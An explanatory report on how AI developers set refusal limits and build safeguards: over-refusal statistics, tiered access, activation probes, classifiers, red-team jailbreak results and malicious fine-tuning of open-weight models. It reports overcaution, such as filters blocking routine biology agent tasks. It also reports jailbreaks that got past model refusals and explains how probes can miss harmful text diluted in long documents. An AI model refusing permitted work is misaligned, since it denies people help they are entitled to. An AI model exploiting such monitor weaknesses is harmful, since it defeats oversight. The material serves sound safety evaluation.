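GPT-5.4 Thinking refused about three in ten harmless requests. The next two models refused far fewer, but were slightly less safe. GPT-6 Astra then gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of severe requests, down from 5.7%, but refused 2.2% of harmless ones, up from 1.1%. Training can therefore improve either safety or over-refusal without making the other much worse.

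An outside test found a larger increase in over-refusals. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risk, has a benchmark called BioTIER that mixes hazardous questions with harmless ones. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the questions SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%, so over-refusals rose almost fivefold. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk questions.

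Agents can have worse problems, because a routine biology task may contain many words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test in which agents had to judge whether a task was acceptable, without doing it. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 refused 60% of the routine tasks. The provider's filter caused two-thirds of those refusals, so it blocked requests to assess a risk.

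### Different limits for different accounts

OpenAI also varies the limits by account. It trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers risky. The model then refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it would otherwise help with. OpenAI can also monitor these accounts more closely, restrict their access to advanced abilities, or ban them.

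OpenAI loosens the limits for vetted users. Qualified organisations can apply for its biology programme, and both individuals and organisations can apply for its cybersecurity programme. Before Astra's release, OpenAI planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers and then extend access through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows that a flaw is real, with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming tasks, the share rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The general public therefore gets almost no help with writing exploits, even though the model they use is capable of it. In a separate test of more advanced requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

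OpenAI doesn't describe an automatic fallback to a weaker model for Astra like the one Anthropic uses for Fable 5. A biologist whose Astra answer is blocked therefore gets less help than a Fable 5 user would, but she doesn't risk having an older model take over the rest of her conversation.

### One layer can hide a fault in another

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why outside testers need to switch some safeguards off. SecureBio asked versions of the model to help evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The system refused every request when all of OpenAI's production safeguards were running, but an early version refused only 2.1% with the biology classifiers off. Earlier models had refused every request in the same test.

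The classifiers had hidden a serious weakness in the model's own refusals, which would have mattered if someone had jailbroken the classifiers or if OpenAI had switched them off for a vetted customer. SecureBio reported the weakness on 30 October and a week later received an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The company had also noticed that this generation of models was less resistant to jailbreaks, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries in response.

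Conversely, a filter can stop an attack that has succeeded against the model. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 found one that barely reduced the model's hacking ability. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the filters on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, which fell to zero after further fixes.

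That last result covers only the attack OpenAI had just fixed. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing, often within hours, and expected to find more. Its testers could see the safety reasoner's thinking and the exact policy wording, which ordinary attackers can't. Four private companies later tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which also considered how much capability the model lost. But OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them.

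### Google's probes and the trouble with long documents

Google has also put probes into live use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on requests related to cyberattacks and found that existing designs performed poorly on inputs much longer than their training examples.

Long documents could be a problem for a probe that averages its scores across tokens. Suppose the probe gives harmless tokens a score of −2 and harmful ones a score of 8. If 50 of 500 tokens are harmful, the average is −1, which corresponds to a 27% probability of harm. If the same 50 tokens are in a 50,000-token document, the average is −1.99 and the probability is 12%, almost exactly what a harmless document would get.

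Using the highest score instead of the average creates the opposite problem, because false alarms become more likely as a text gets longer. If a probe wrongly flags one token in 100,000 and its errors are independent, it would raise a false alarm on about 0.5% of harmless 500-token texts but 39% of 50,000-token ones. A long report or a large body of code can reach that length.

Kramár and colleagues proposed several new probe designs that handle long inputs better. They also had to train the probes on more varied examples to make them reliable on other unfamiliar inputs, such as conversations with many turns and attacks that adapt to the filter. The best accuracy for the money came from pairing a probe with a prompted classifier, a language model that judges text according to written instructions. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini products.

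Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have therefore settled on much the same design, in which a lightweight check of the model's activations determines when to run one that needs more computing power. Their agreement is decent evidence that the design is practical at scale, but weaker evidence that it stops determined attackers, since all three companies have the same strong reason to save computing power.

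Google has strengthened its filtering in biology as well. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous questions rose by almost 30% within three months because Google added refusals to the model's API. The model still answered harmless questions as often as before. At least on this benchmark, a developer can evidently make a finished model considerably safer by adding a filter, without increasing over-refusal.

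### Letting the model do the refusing

xAI relies more on the model's own judgement. LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 controls its refusals mainly through its trained behaviour, whereas the other models it analysed overwhelmingly depend on separate moderation. It found no mistaken refusals by Grok, while other models' stricter safeguards often blocked harmless work such as designing cancer vaccines.

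An agent that can refuse requests itself can use evidence that might never reach a text filter. xAI describes Grok comparing a request's stated purpose with the files in its working environment, and refusing when the two don't match. Grok could also identify a task's purpose when someone had disguised dangerous material with misleading filenames or encryption.

Relying on trained refusals is a weakness because a jailbreak targets the same judgement that is supposed to stop it. Trained refusals can also disappear quickly between one model and the next, as they did in an early version of GPT-6.2. Without a separate filter, nothing else would have blocked the requests that version no longer refused.

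### When the filter stays behind

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It could not rely on monitors to protect the models after release. Before publishing them, it filtered material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, then tried to find out how dangerous malicious users could make the models.

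OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing available, and on hacking exercises. This "malicious fine-tuning" is a harder test than asking the released model dangerous questions, because it assumes that an attacker will remove the model's refusals.

The fine-tuned models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both subjects. gpt-oss might have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from other open models. The test is good evidence about the risk of that release, but it doesn't show how much the data filtering contributed. Measuring that would have required an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

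Evo 2, a DNA model developed by a team led by the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, is a clearer example of withholding. Its developers trained it in 2025 on genomes from across the living world but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As intended, the published model was poor at predicting the sequences of those viruses.

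In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could undo this exclusion. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting viruses outside that set. It could also identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity, but only weakly, with an AUC of 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. The fine-tuning had therefore restored only part of the capability the developers withheld. In the protein-model experiments described earlier, Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery can take few resources for anyone who has the sequences.

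### Weakening a closed model in training

A company that keeps its weights private can also reduce a capability in training, but it has less reason to, because it can use filters instead and still sell the full capability to vetted customers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it disclosed that it had experimented with selectively reducing the model's cybersecurity abilities during training. It also added classifiers to block high-risk requests, which suggests that it didn't consider the reduction enough on its own.

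Opus 4.7 was weaker at cybersecurity than Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was then withholding from the public. Opus 4.7 was also less capable in general, so the gap in cybersecurity can't show how much the experiment achieved.

OpenAI's recent models have kept much of their dangerous ability. SecureBio tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, and it scored 69.8% on a DNA screening test that the public version refuses to attempt. Refusals and filters provide almost all of the protection in that case.

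### How much harm gets through

OpenAI disclosed more than many developers do by publishing recall figures for GPT-5.6, but it didn't publish a matching false-positive rate, which matters because a filter that blocked every message would have a recall of 100%. The figures also depend on OpenAI's own definition of harm. Its monitors caught 94.8% of the harmful biology cases in its test, yet GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66.2% of the questions that SecureBio thought it should refuse.

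The two tests used different questions, and part of the gap probably comes from answers that OpenAI's policy allows but SecureBio would prefer to block. SecureBio has noted that when GPT-5.6 answered instead of refusing, its answers varied widely in risk. An outsider can't tell how much of the gap is disagreement over policy and how much is failure without seeing the questions and answers. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and withholds some of the details because they could help attackers.

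A developer would struggle to measure the share of real harm its filter misses, even if it wanted to publish the figure. Suppose again that ten exchanges in a million are harmful, and that the filter misses 5.2% of them, as OpenAI's did in its biology test. Reviewers would have to read about two million unflagged exchanges to find one miss. They can search more efficiently by starting with suspicious accounts, or they can test the filter with harmful requests, but both methods work best on the kinds of attack they already know.
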